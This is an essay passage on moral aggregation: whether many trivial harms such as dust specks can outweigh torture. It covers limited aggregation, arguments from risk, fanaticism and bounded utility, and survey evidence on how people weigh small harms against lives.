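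Hart accepts the reversal and explains it. Values don't always combine simply, as when a football team of weaker players wins because they play well together. Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the merged case, we match the limbs with the paraplegia, which outweighs them. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, so the fingers remain irrelevant. Matching claims also lets us give better explanations to the people we don't help, because we can tell them that we are treating patients with similar injuries.

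Horton had anticipated that someone might accept the reversal. Suppose one pair of buttons lets you save either the death group or the limb group, and another pair lets you save either the paraplegia group or the finger group. If your arms are too short to press a button in each pair at once, you make two separate choices and save the limb group and the finger group. With slightly longer arms, you could make one combined choice and save the other two groups instead.

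Hart answers that arm length is irrelevant, because the choices are separate as long as pressing one button leaves both buttons in the other pair available. They become a single choice only if it doesn't, for example because shared wiring means that saving the limbs makes it impossible to prevent the paraplegia. The answer then depends on the wiring instead of arm length. But the wiring only rules out two mixed combinations that we weren't going to choose, yet it reverses our choice between the other two, which violates Alpha again.

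A related dispute is whether trivial claims may break ties. In an example of Kamm's, we can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks we should toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, explain this by fairness, since letting the sore throat decide would deprive someone of a 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats could outweigh. If Kamm's judgment were a claim about which outcome is better, it would violate the axioms. Anonymity implies that saving either person is equally good, and Pareto implies that also curing the sore throat is better.

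Bourguignon and Mossé use this explanation against views on which middling harms can make trivial ones count. Suppose one death ties with ten severe illnesses, and ten severe illnesses tie with a thousand mild ones. If we can prevent either one death or 1,001 mild illnesses, we should prevent the death. Some theorists say we should switch if ten severe illnesses are added to each side. The second side's severe illnesses then match the death, and its mild illnesses outweigh the first side's severe ones. But everything except one mild illness is now tied, so that illness determines whether we prevent the death. Anyone who agrees with Kamm about the sore throat should reject the switch. The switch also violates separability, because adding the same patients to both sides changes which side we should help.

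### Three islands in the fog

Limiting pairwise verdicts to their own sets of options doesn't help with the case in Kowalczyk's *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (2024). A captain carries medicine that people on three islands need. Without it, the one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Because of thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is in one of three equally likely positions. From each position it can reach only two islands, and the people on the farther of the two will have a stressful wait.

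| Nearer island | Farther island | Relevance view favors |
|---|---|---|
| A (one death) | B (a thousand arms) | B |
| B (a thousand arms) | C (a million fingers) | C |
| C (a million fingers) | A (one death) | A |

A relevance view favors the farther island wherever the ship is, so it seems the captain should go there without waiting for the fog to clear. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether the captain heads for the nearer or the farther island. Heading for the nearer one also spares them the wait, which gives everyone a better prospect, so ex ante Pareto favors it.

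The captain has only two options throughout, to head for the nearer island or the farther one, so a defender can't attribute the conflict to a change in the options. The argument also doesn't assume transitivity, anonymity, or that any risk of death is worth taking to avoid a lesser harm.

Kowalczyk describes two ways to keep limited aggregation. One compares people's expected harms and sends the captain to the nearer island, even though limited aggregation would favor the farther island if the captain knew the ship's position, whatever it was. The other determines which harms are relevant in each possible position and sends the captain to the farther island, even though every islander, if rational and self-interested, would vote for a captain who promised to go to the nearer one.

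## What changes when the torture is only a risk?

The islanders in the fog all faced serious harms, but people also run small risks of disaster for trivial benefits. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the earlier example of driving to a pharmacy to cure a headache. Defenders of the utilitarian verdict use such everyday choices to argue that enough minor harms are worse than one certain disaster.

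### The argument from risk

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, needs only two premises besides transitivity:

- Risk: it is better that one person die than that five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- Many headaches: it is better that five million people each face that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.

It is hard to deny that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, because those risks would kill five people on average. If the risks are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least two people will die. The second premise, that these risks are better than five million day-long headaches, relies on what people accept for themselves. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post cites a road death rate of 8.61 per 100,000 people in rich countries in 2023. At that rate,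 an average person there runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the road about every four days. By transitivity, the two premises imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

The same reasoning works for specks. Imagine 10^20 people, about 12 billion times as many as are alive today. Each can either get a speck or run a 1-in-10^20 risk of fifty years of torture.

1. For each person, the risk is better than the speck.
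2. By ex ante Pareto, it is better overall if everyone runs the risk than if everyone gets a speck.
3. One certain torture is no worse than 10^20 separate risks, which produce one torture on average.
4. By transitivity, one torture is better than 10^20 specks.

In the earlier argument about Ana, a draw guaranteed exactly one victim. Here the risks are separate, so there is a 37% chance of no victim, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of several. Someone could doubt step 3 because everybody might escape. Norcross's factor of five removes most of that doubt. If each person's risk is 5 in 10^20, the chance that everybody escapes is below 1%, yet each person's risk is still minute. It equals the risk of dying on the road in 18 billionths of a second, at the death rate above. Even if fifty years of torture is a million times as bad as dying in a crash, the risk is no worse than the road risk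 people run in about a fiftieth of a second of ordinary life.

Bentham's Bulldog credits a different version to the philosopher Michael Huemer. It replaces ex ante Pareto with a form of separability. Suppose we can either prevent everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or take a 1-in-N chance of preventing one torture, where N is Rayo's number, one of the largest numbers anyone has defined. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. Now imagine N galaxies, each with the same choice. If separability holds, so that events in distant galaxies don't affect which option is better here, then each galaxy we switch to preventing stubbed toes is an improvement. By transitivity, it is better to prevent the stubbed toes everywhere, even though we give up preventing about one torture.

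In this version, the people with sore toes don't have to be the people at risk of torture, so we can't defend its starting point by saying that people would choose the risk for themselves. That makes the starting point easier to resist.

### Refusing any risk of torture

Lexical views reject step 1 because they rank any chance of torture as worse than any number of guaranteed specks. One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post accepted this kind of result, preferring to prevent a 10^-100 chance of one second of agony rather than 10^100 years of guaranteed pain one level below it, if those years consist of separate experiences.

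Almost anything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will end up in agony, so on a lexical view dust specks would hardly ever affect what we should do in practice. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, the main reason to avoid stubbing a toe would be the remote chance that it leads to agony.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how a believer in lexical priority could treat uncertain cases, and finds a problem with each approach. One of his examples of lexical priority is the view that punishing an innocent person is worse than any amount of lesser harm.

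- If the slightest chance of innocence is enough to rule out punishment, courts can never punish anyone.
- If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the priority almost never matters, because almost nothing is certain.
- If the priority applies above a threshold, such as a 1% chance of innocence, each conviction can be acceptable although the series of convictions isn't. A court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 100,000 is extremely careful, but a million such convictions will punish about ten innocent people.

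The threshold therefore conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is fine whether or not we do the other, it should be fine to do both.

A threshold for the risk of torture has the same difficulty. We could ignore any risk to a single person below 1 in 5 million, but then everyone may take the 1-in-10^20 risk, and step 1 holds after all. We could instead apply the threshold to the chance that anyone at all is tortured. Then 20 trillion people may take the risk to avoid specks, but a larger group may not, even though each extra person endangers only themselves.

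Smith adds a probability threshold to the calculation with pairs. We drop every outcome whose probability is below it, adjust the probabilities of the others, and then compare the options as before. If the drive to the pharmacy has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone and the threshold is 1 in 5 million, we can ignore the possible death and go.

Smith also describes a case that makes this method unstable. Your friend has a headache, and you have ten million pills that look the same, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. The chance of picking the poisoned pill is below the threshold, so you may give your friend a pill. But you are just as unlikely to pick any particular painkiller. If picking each pill counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is below the threshold, leaving nothing to base a decision on.

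*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) discusses the general problem and offers a repair. We sort a gamble's results from worst to best and ignore a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This rule no longer depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, but it gives absurd results near the threshold. If the chance of 10^80 tortures is just below the threshold, it counts as no worse than a slightly higher chance of one speck.

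### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

A critic can agree that each person would be sensible to take the risk and still reject step 2, because the critic judges the arrangement by how it will turn out, as Parfit does when he rejects ex ante Pareto. If 10^20 people each run a 1-in-10^20 risk of fifty years of agony, there will probably be a victim, whose complaint will be about the agony itself and not the risk of it.

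Norcross's defense of his speed limit example partly supports this critic. He argues that deaths from higher speed limits are no less bad because nobody can identify the victims. If a governor bombs a city to kill the few survivors of a disaster, it makes no difference whether he first finds out their names. Norcross also imagines an official who unplugs a machine that was about to spare one of two prisoners at random. Both die, and there is no fact about which of them would have lived, but the official has done something as bad as killing one person.

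If victims matter just as much when chance selects them, the critic can say that specks no more justify torturing a random person than they justify torturing Ana.

A serious drawback of the critic's position is that it overrides what everyone wants. If each trip to the pharmacy for headache pills carries a 1-in-10-million risk of death for the driver, 300 million trips will cause about 30 deaths. Someone who judges by outcomes and thinks that headaches are irrelevant to deaths would have to forbid the trips, although every driver would rather go.

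The answer also depends on how many people are choosing. If Ana were the only person alive, few critics would stop her from taking a 1-in-10^20 risk of torture to avoid a speck, since she would almost certainly be fine. If 10^20 people each take that risk, someone will probably be tortured. Somewhere between those two numbers, the critic has to start overriding people's choices, although each person faces the same trade-off as Ana did.

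Under limited aggregation, the verdict often depends on whether we assess claims by prospects or by outcomes. The table uses the earlier cutoff, a tenth of the strength of the strongest competing claim.

| Choice | Judged by prospects | Judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Give 10^20 people a speck each, or pick one of them at random for torture | Pick one at random | Give them the specks |
| Save one person from certain torture, or spare a billion people a 1% risk of it | Save the one person | Spare the billion people |

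In the choice about specks, the draw gives everyone a better prospect, so nobody has a claim against it before it is held. But whoever loses then has a claim that makes all the specks irrelevant.

Relying only on prospects gives the wrong answer in the other choice. Each of the billion people faces a 1% risk of torture, so each has a claim only a hundredth as strong as the one person's, and none of their claims count. We would therefore save the one person and let about ten million others suffer the same torture.

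Huemer finds a similar problem with limiting the risk we may impose on any one person. A 10% limit would forbid a 10.1% chance of torturing one person, but it would let us pick one of ten groups of a million people at random and torture everyone in it, because nobody's risk would exceed 10%.

Judging by prospects can also make the verdict depend on whether we know who the victim is. Suppose a computer has already drawn the victim's name, but nobody has read it. Everyone's chance of being tortured is still 1 in 10^20, so the torture is better than the specks. Once we read the name, one person faces certain torture, and the specks become better. This happens whoever the victim is, so we know before reading the name that we will change our minds.

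### Fanaticism and the linear utility hypothesis

Someone who accepts the argument from risk and adds up specks without limit has a different problem with small probabilities. With the earlier figures, the sum rule makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of specks for more than 2 quintillion people worse than one certain torture. It then favors torturing someone to remove that chance, even though almost certainly nobody would get a speck without the torture. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" when a view lets tiny chances of vast outcomes outweigh certain and substantial ones.

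Fanaticism follows from maximizing expected utility when utility has no upper limit. A chance p of getting y is better than getting x for certain if

p × u(y) > u(x)

which means that u(y) has to be more than u(x)/p. If utility is unbounded, some outcome is good enough to meet this condition, however small p is. In a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to torture 3^^^3 people if you refuse. You may think that the chance he is telling the truth is only one in 10^100, but the expected harm is still enormous.

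The vNM axioms don't force anyone into this position, because they don't determine how utility changes with the number of lives. A further assumption, sometimes called the linear utility hypothesis, is that a thousand inhabited planets have a thousand times the utility of one, whatever else exists.

Most people's preferences don't fit the linear utility hypothesis. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilization of 10^100 happy people for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90% chance of extinction now. Under the hypothesis, the gamble is ten times as good, yet most people would refuse it, and they can do so without violating any vNM axiom. Adding a fixed penalty for extinction would not solve the problem in general, because multiplying both populations by a large enough number would make the penalty negligible.

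Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, points out that the proof of the vNM theorem he presents assumes bounded utility, which doesn't lead to fanaticism. He does think some long shots are worth taking, such as a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives over saving one for certain. The usual defense, that such choices save more lives in the long run, doesn't help someone who faces the choice only once. Carlsmith says he doesn't know what separates reasonable long shots from fanatical ones. His best guess involves bounded utility, though he doesn't expect to like the result.

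A bound answers the specks objection only if it limits the total badness of specks across people. The vNM axioms allow such a bound, although it conflicts with ex ante Pareto. Bounding each person's own utility instead makes torture only finitely bad for its victim, which makes step 1 of the argument from risk easier to accept.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding fanaticism always has a drawback, whether or not we maximize expected utility. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. He keeps offering tickets, each with ten times as many years and a probability 0.1% lower than the last.

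| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three features:

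- Recklessness: for any certain gain, however large, an arbitrarily small chance of some greater finite gain is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the size of a gain can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Intransitivity: each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the gain can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Starting from a certain gain, we can then lower the probability as far as we like in small steps, each of which is an improvement. By transitivity, the final long shot is better than the certain gain, so the theory is reckless.

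Bounded utility leads to timidity. Suppose that the value of extra years is

value = years / (years + 1 million)

which never reaches 1. Someone who maximizes this value accepts the first nine trades and then has a 99.1% chance of a billion years. They refuse the tenth, and would refuse it even if it offered 3^^^3 years, because a billion years already has 99.9% of the greatest possible value.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests using a threshold here too, treating each fall in probability as too small to count. But 50,000 such falls reduce the probability from certainty to almost zero, so someone who ignores each one ends up with the last ticket. Avoiding that requires another threshold for the final probability, which has the problems already described.

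The same three options arise for harms. The sum rule is reckless about specks, since a tiny chance of enough specks can be worse than any certain harm. A theory that caps the total badness of specks is timid about them. Lexical views prevent specks from outweighing torture, but they don't avoid fanaticism. They still add up tortures, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of more than a trillion tortures is worse than one certain torture.

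### What a bound costs

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially implausible for harms, because each further year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before. A ceiling on badness also encourages gambling with terrible outcomes, as in the earlier coin flip for two billion people.

Even for benefits, timidity conflicts with some very plausible judgments. In one example, a raffle gives us a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This looks like a clear improvement. We can change it again so that the numbers are 100,000 and 998, and so on. After a thousand changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise save nobody. If a timid theory implies that the original raffle was at least as good as the final one, it must also imply that at least one of the changes wasn't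 an improvement, although each multiplied the usual number of lives saved by ten and reduced the number saved in the rare failures by only one.

A bound can also make a trivial harm outweigh an enormous benefit. If ten billion happy years are close enough to the limit, then increasing them to 10^80 if a fair coin lands heads isn't worth one extra second of misery if it lands tails.

A bound on utility doesn't rule out every strange preference for long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life was just as good in the past. We can either modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right, or benefit a few people if an unlikely conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world is already so close to the upper limit that further benefits hardly count. A bounded theory can therefore favour helping the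 few people in the unlikely case.

But without a bound, even simple gambles with specks give bizarre results. Suppose a machine has a 1/2 chance of giving specks to 2 people, a 1/4 chance of giving them to 4, a 1/8 chance of giving them to 8, and so on. This is a harmful version of the St. Petersburg gamble, a classic puzzle about infinite expected value. Each possibility adds one speck to the expected number, which is therefore infinite. The machine has a 99.9% chance of affecting no more than 1,024 people, but someone who adds up specks without limit must rank it as worse than a trillion certain tortures.

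The gamble is also worse than each of its possible results, since it always produces a finite number of specks. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a problem of this kind. It must violate at least one of two principles. The first is that gamble A is better than gamble B if A is better than every possible result of B. The second, which is even more plausible, is that A is at least as good as B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens.

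Recklessness also leads to "infinity obsession", in which any chance of an infinite gain is better than any certain finite gain. With harms, for any probability above zero, some finite number of specks is large enough that this chance of them is worse than a trillion certain tortures. Infinitely many specks are worse than any finite number, so the same chance of infinitely many specks is also worse than the trillion tortures.

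## How far can the judgment against torture be trusted?

Avoiding the torture verdict means giving up at least one axiom, and the main reason to do so is that the verdict seems plainly false. That reason is weaker if few people think the verdict is false, or if they think so only because nobody can picture an enormous number of victims.

Nobody has had to choose between torture and 3^^^3 dust specks, but Oregon's 1990 decision to put tooth capping ahead of treatment for appendicitis raised a similar conflict. State officials had ranked treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a unit of benefit worth as much to a patient as a year in full health. According to figures the physician David Hadorn published in 1991, capping a tooth cost about $38 and gained 0.32 QALYs, while removing an appendix cost about $5,700 and gained about 47. For the price of one appendix operation, the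 state could cap 150 teeth and gain about 48 QALYs, slightly more than it would gain by saving one patient's life.

The public outrage led Oregon to abandon the ranking by cost-effectiveness, as *Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve 2018) recounts. For its 1991 list, the commission first sorted treatments into 17 categories, placing at the top treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery. Commissioners then moved some treatments up or down by hand. The federal government rejected this version in 1992, out of concern that it discriminated against disabled people, and approved a further revision in 1993.

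The outrage doesn't prove that Oregonians refused to add up small benefits. The two treatments ranked almost level, so a modest extra weight for severe illness would have put treating appendicitis well ahead. A Norwegian committee has proposed counting a QALY three times as much for someone with a large health burden as for someone with a small one. With that weight, it would take about 440 capped teeth to outweigh one life, instead of about 147.

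Voorhoeve suspects that many people object to the comparison however large the number. Dutch policy comes closer to this view. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), the Dutch health authority accepts costs of up to €80,000 per QALY for the most severe conditions and €20,000 for the mildest ones it covers. But an illness that deprives a patient of less than 0.1 QALYs a year has no claim on money that could save lives. This applies even to someone who loses 0.09 QALYs a year for sixty years, a total of 5.4.

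### What people say in surveys

Researchers have mostly asked about illness or income, not torture. In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people would have to be cured of a lesser condition to "equal the benefit" of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. For a small cyst on the hand that occasionally hurts, 40.5% answered that no number would be enough, compared with 4.8% for a benign brain tumor that causes debilitating headaches.

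In 2007, Laura Damschroder and colleagues put similar choices to 827 people, a sample meant to represent the US population. Forty percent would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, but only 7% would do so if the million had paraplegia. They then asked those who refused whether there was any number of people in the world that would change their minds, and 59% said no.

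In Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas's 1998 survey of 83 Spanish students, a majority preferred saving ten newborns to relieving moderate pain in a "very large number" of people. When the ailments were much worse, a majority preferred treating that many people to saving the newborns. The published results give only the majority's answers, so we can't tell how many students held both views.

In a 2015 study, the economists Frank Cowell, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden asked 642 British and Norwegian students about income. One question was whether it would be a good idea for every rich person to lose £1, no matter how many there are, if one poor person gained enough. Majorities rejected sacrificing the worst-off for tiny gains to many rich people, and majorities also rejected giving the worst-off absolute priority. By Voorhoeve's count, 33% approved of the £1 losses and also rejected absolute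 priority, a combination to which Fleurbaey and Tungodden's impossibility result applies. He adds that some students may have thought that losing £1 makes no difference to a rich person, and that others may have disliked any forced transfer.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve tried to correct several weaknesses in the earlier health surveys. Their 389 participants were broadly representative of the UK population, and all of them had ranked three conditions in the expected order of severity: a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, paraplegia, and a fatal autoimmune disorder. Participants first chose between curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and curing 100 people of one of the other conditions. Those who put the fatal disorder first then said how many cures of the other condition would deserve equal priority, or that no number would be enough. 71% of participants said no number would be enough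 when the other condition was the nail disease, compared with 13% when it was paraplegia.

In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff reused Ubel's cases of appendicitis, a tumor and a cyst, and added a damaged knee. They asked participants which of two operating rooms a hospital manager should choose for every pairing of the four conditions. They recruited 127 people in the United States, and 77 passed their checks.

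In the table, people who "add partly" let some lesser harms outweigh a graver one but refuse in other cases.

| Survey | Participants | Add fully | Add partly | Never add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 | 59.5% | 35.7% | 4.8% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 | 76.4% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 | 10–12% | 25–33% | 12% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | 77 | 3% | 58% | 39% |

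The share of people who add fully ranges from 3% to 76%, partly because the categories differ. Voorhoeve calculated the first two rows from published data and counted everyone who didn't refuse as adding fully. Paralysis in one foot is far from trivial, so some of the 76.4% might still refuse to add up cysts or specks. Kneer and Viehoff count people as adding fully only if they named a number in all six comparisons, and a single refusal was enough to move someone into the next column.

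At least 44% of the participants in the British survey fit none of the three columns. Most of them gave paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority even when each program would cure 100 people. Some may have been unwilling to choose. Others may hold a view like the philosopher John Taurek's, who thought that a bystander may take the side of anyone affected. On this view, if you may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, a bystander may save your legs too. About 20% of participants gave the two programs equal priority although they rated paraplegia as considerably less severe than the fatal disorder.

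### Better outcomes and right choices

Wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. Ubel's students compared benefits, whereas Kneer and Viehoff's participants said what a hospital manager should do. For cysts against appendicitis, 40.5% of Ubel's students said that no number was enough, compared with 94% of Kneer and Viehoff's participants. For the brain tumor, the shares were 4.8% and 68%. The samples also differed, but Damschroder and colleagues too found that people were far more likely to answer "no number" when choosing whom to cure than when comparing benefits.

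Voorhoeve considers the benefit wording a flaw, because someone can believe that curing the cysts would do more good in total and still think it wrong to let ten people die. He is right if the aim is to test theories about how to act. But the objection to the sum rule concerns which outcome is worse, and the benefit wording is better for testing that. About 60% of Ubel's students named some number of cured cysts that would equal ten saved lives. Forty-two students are too few to settle the matter, but the highest refusal rates come from questions about what someone should do, and those answers can be consistent with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes.

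A second experiment by Kneer and Viehoff, based on Kamm's sore throat case, shows the difference. Its 109 participants read about Sally, who can save either Ms. Smith or Ms. Jones from a lethal snake bite. If she saves Ms. Jones, she can also give Mr. Jones an aspirin for a mild headache. Saving Ms. Jones has the better outcome, yet 55% said that Sally should toss a coin, presumably to be fair to Ms. Smith. When Mr. Jones faced a mild headache about once a week from a chronic disease, 67% said that Sally should save his wife and 22% said that she should toss a coin.

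Some changes in presentation affected people's answers less. Luptakova and Voorhoeve told one group that the health system already covered the fatal disorder and another that it covered only the milder conditions. The first group refused trade-offs somewhat more often than a control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, finances and other characteristics.

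### Insensitivity to large numbers

Some philosophers who accept full aggregation, including Parfit and Broome, have warned against trusting intuitions about very large numbers. The best-known evidence comes from a 1993 study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

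People may have been answering a slightly different question, because the questionnaires also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which all sound small. Many people may also have a fixed amount in mind for a good cause. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys and found that in most of them people offered more money for larger benefits, though the increase was often much less than proportional.

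The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll apply the idea to human lives. They suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88, although the 88th life matters as much as the first. Voorhoeve points out that the data they cite support a different effect, in which people respond to the share of a group they save. Saving 1,000 people out of 2,000 seems better than saving 1,000 out of 10,000. If people judged dust specks this way, giving everybody a speck should seem especially bad, which is the opposite of what the debunking argument requires.

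Diminishing sensitivity also can't explain the survey answers by itself. In the British survey, people who said that no number of nail disease cases could outweigh 100 lives usually said that some number of paraplegia cases could. Voorhoeve explains that the total felt value of curing each condition would need an upper limit, which would have to be higher for worse conditions. Suppose that saving ten lives has a felt value of 20, and that the felt value of cures can't exceed 5 for cysts but can approach 50 for brain tumors. Then some number of tumors outweighs the lives, but no number of cysts does. This is the same bounded curve as before, but here it describes people's feelings instead of making a claim about what matters.

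Voorhoeve finds no evidence of such a limit. Young children asked to place numbers on a line from 0 to 10 put 3 in the middle. This suggests a roughly logarithmic sense of number, and logarithms have no upper limit. By fourth grade, children put 3 in the right place.

A true limit may not be necessary, however. Suppose that ten lives feel 50 times as important as one cyst, and that the felt importance of n cysts is log₂(1 + n). It would then take about 1.1 quadrillion cysts to feel as important as ten lives, which is more than 100,000 times the number of people alive. Someone with this sense of numbers couldn't picture that many cysts, so they would very likely answer that no number is enough.

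If we can't trust our feelings about huge numbers, though, we can't trust them about minute probabilities either. The argument from risk requires us to judge whether a 1-in-10^20 chance of torture is better than a speck, and nobody can picture that chance any better than they can picture 10^20 people. Its defenders have to rely on calculation, for example by comparing the risk with that of spending a fraction of a second on the road. That comparison is informative, but it already assumes that a risk's badness is proportional to its probability.

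### Sympathy with one person at a time

Voorhoeve also offers an explanation in which refusing to add up trivial harms is not a mistake. It builds on his test of how far people may favor themselves. People imagine themselves in the place of each person affected, one at a time. If the choice is between sparing someone a cyst and saving a life, they favor saving the life from every standpoint. If the alternative to saving a life is sparing someone a painful brain tumor, the standpoints conflict, and people decide by considering how many are affected on each side.

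He proposes two ways to tell this explanation apart from insensitivity to numbers. If people reason by sympathy, the harms they let add up against a life should be the same ones they think a person may avoid even if a stranger dies as a result. People might also make circular choices, as in his example of a death, paraplegia and lost fingers. A felt value with an upper limit can't produce this pattern, because it gives each option a fixed value whatever the alternatives are.

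Kneer and Viehoff tested the first prediction on 138 people. In one question, a hospital near a sawmill could either treat many severed fingers or save one patient with a head injury every three months, and 66% said that no number of fingers could outweigh the life. The same people then imagined a stranger in a burning building and chose the most serious harm they would be morally required to accept to save that person. If Voorhoeve's explanation is right, that 66%, and only they, should think they must give up a finger to save the stranger. The correlation between the two answers was very small and not statistically significant.

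The detailed answers fit Voorhoeve's explanation better than that result suggests. Among those who let lost fingers add up, about 60% thought that they could refuse to lose a finger, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction he predicts. But 41% is a large share to give answers that his explanation rules out. Kneer and Viehoff also stress that his argument concerns what morality permits, so ordinary people's answers can't refute it.

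Even if sympathy moves people, a utilitarian can ask why we should trust it here. Voorhoeve accepts that we can imagine being one person but not being a group, and cites research suggesting that people who reason from sympathy alone ignore numbers. This looks like a limit of imagination too. His best reply is that people don't ignore numbers altogether, since most let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death. That supports a two-stage rule for choosing whom to help, but it gives much less support to the claim that a world with one torture is worse than a world with any number of specks.

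### Principles against cases

Some defenders of the sum rule argue that when a principle and a judgment about a case conflict, the principle usually deserves more trust. Fifty years of torture is easier to picture vividly than a speck, which could bias a judgment about the case, whereas transitivity is abstract. Huemer argued in 2008 that formal principles of this kind are less exposed to emotional and cultural bias than judgments about particular cases. The surveys lend this some support, because the answers about cysts seem to depend heavily on the wording.

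Transitivity is the only plainly formal principle among those that conflict with the judgment against torture. Continuity and ex ante Pareto are substantive claims about risk, and people accept them largely because they give sensible answers in familiar cases, such as the drive to the pharmacy. If such a principle gives a terrible answer in an unfamiliar case, we can reasonably conclude that it was too general. Anonymity has a better claim to independent support, since it expresses the idea that nobody matters more than anyone else.

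Many people don't find even simple axioms obvious when they meet them in a questionnaire. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel to compare lists of incomes such as these:

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

The only difference between A and B is that B transfers income from the third person to the second, who is poorer, so under the Pigou-Dalton principle B can't be worse. In questions of this kind, 47% of answers agreed with the stronger version of the principle, on which such a transfer is an improvement. When the students read that version in words, only 33% accepted it. One likely reason is that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the second poorest. Counting that gap against the transfer violates separability, because the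 poorest person's income is the same in A and B.

Only 54% agreed that raising one person's income without lowering anyone else's makes a community better off. People may feel worse off when others get richer, so this isn't clear evidence that they reject the Pareto principle. Still, a utilitarian who dismisses the judgment about torture as a popular error can't defend the axioms on the grounds that most people accept them.

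Neither side has to accept first reactions. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, we revise principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, and we give weight only to judgments we hold confidently after reflection. Participants in the British survey took about six minutes on average, and Luptakova and Voorhoeve acknowledge that discussion might have changed the answers. In reply to such doubts, Kneer and Viehoff cite experiments in which encouraging people to reflect made little difference, though those experiments were not about adding up harms.

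How confident someone can be in the judgment depends on how confident they are that all the principles are true together. The argument about Ana and the lottery used five. Someone who is 95% confident in each has doubts that add up to 25%, so they should be at least 75% confident that all five are true and at most 25% confident that torture is worse than any number of specks. To be 90% confident in that judgment, they would need doubts that add up to at least 90%, an average of at least 18% per principle. That much doubt about ex ante Pareto, which Parfit rejected outright, isn't absurd.

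The spectrum argument looks more threatening because each of its small steps seems almost certain. But it needs all thousand steps to be true, and a critic can be more than 99.9% confident in each one while being 90% confident that one of them is false. If at most one step is false and the critic has no idea which, that 90% is spread over a thousand steps, which leaves a doubt of only 0.09% about each.
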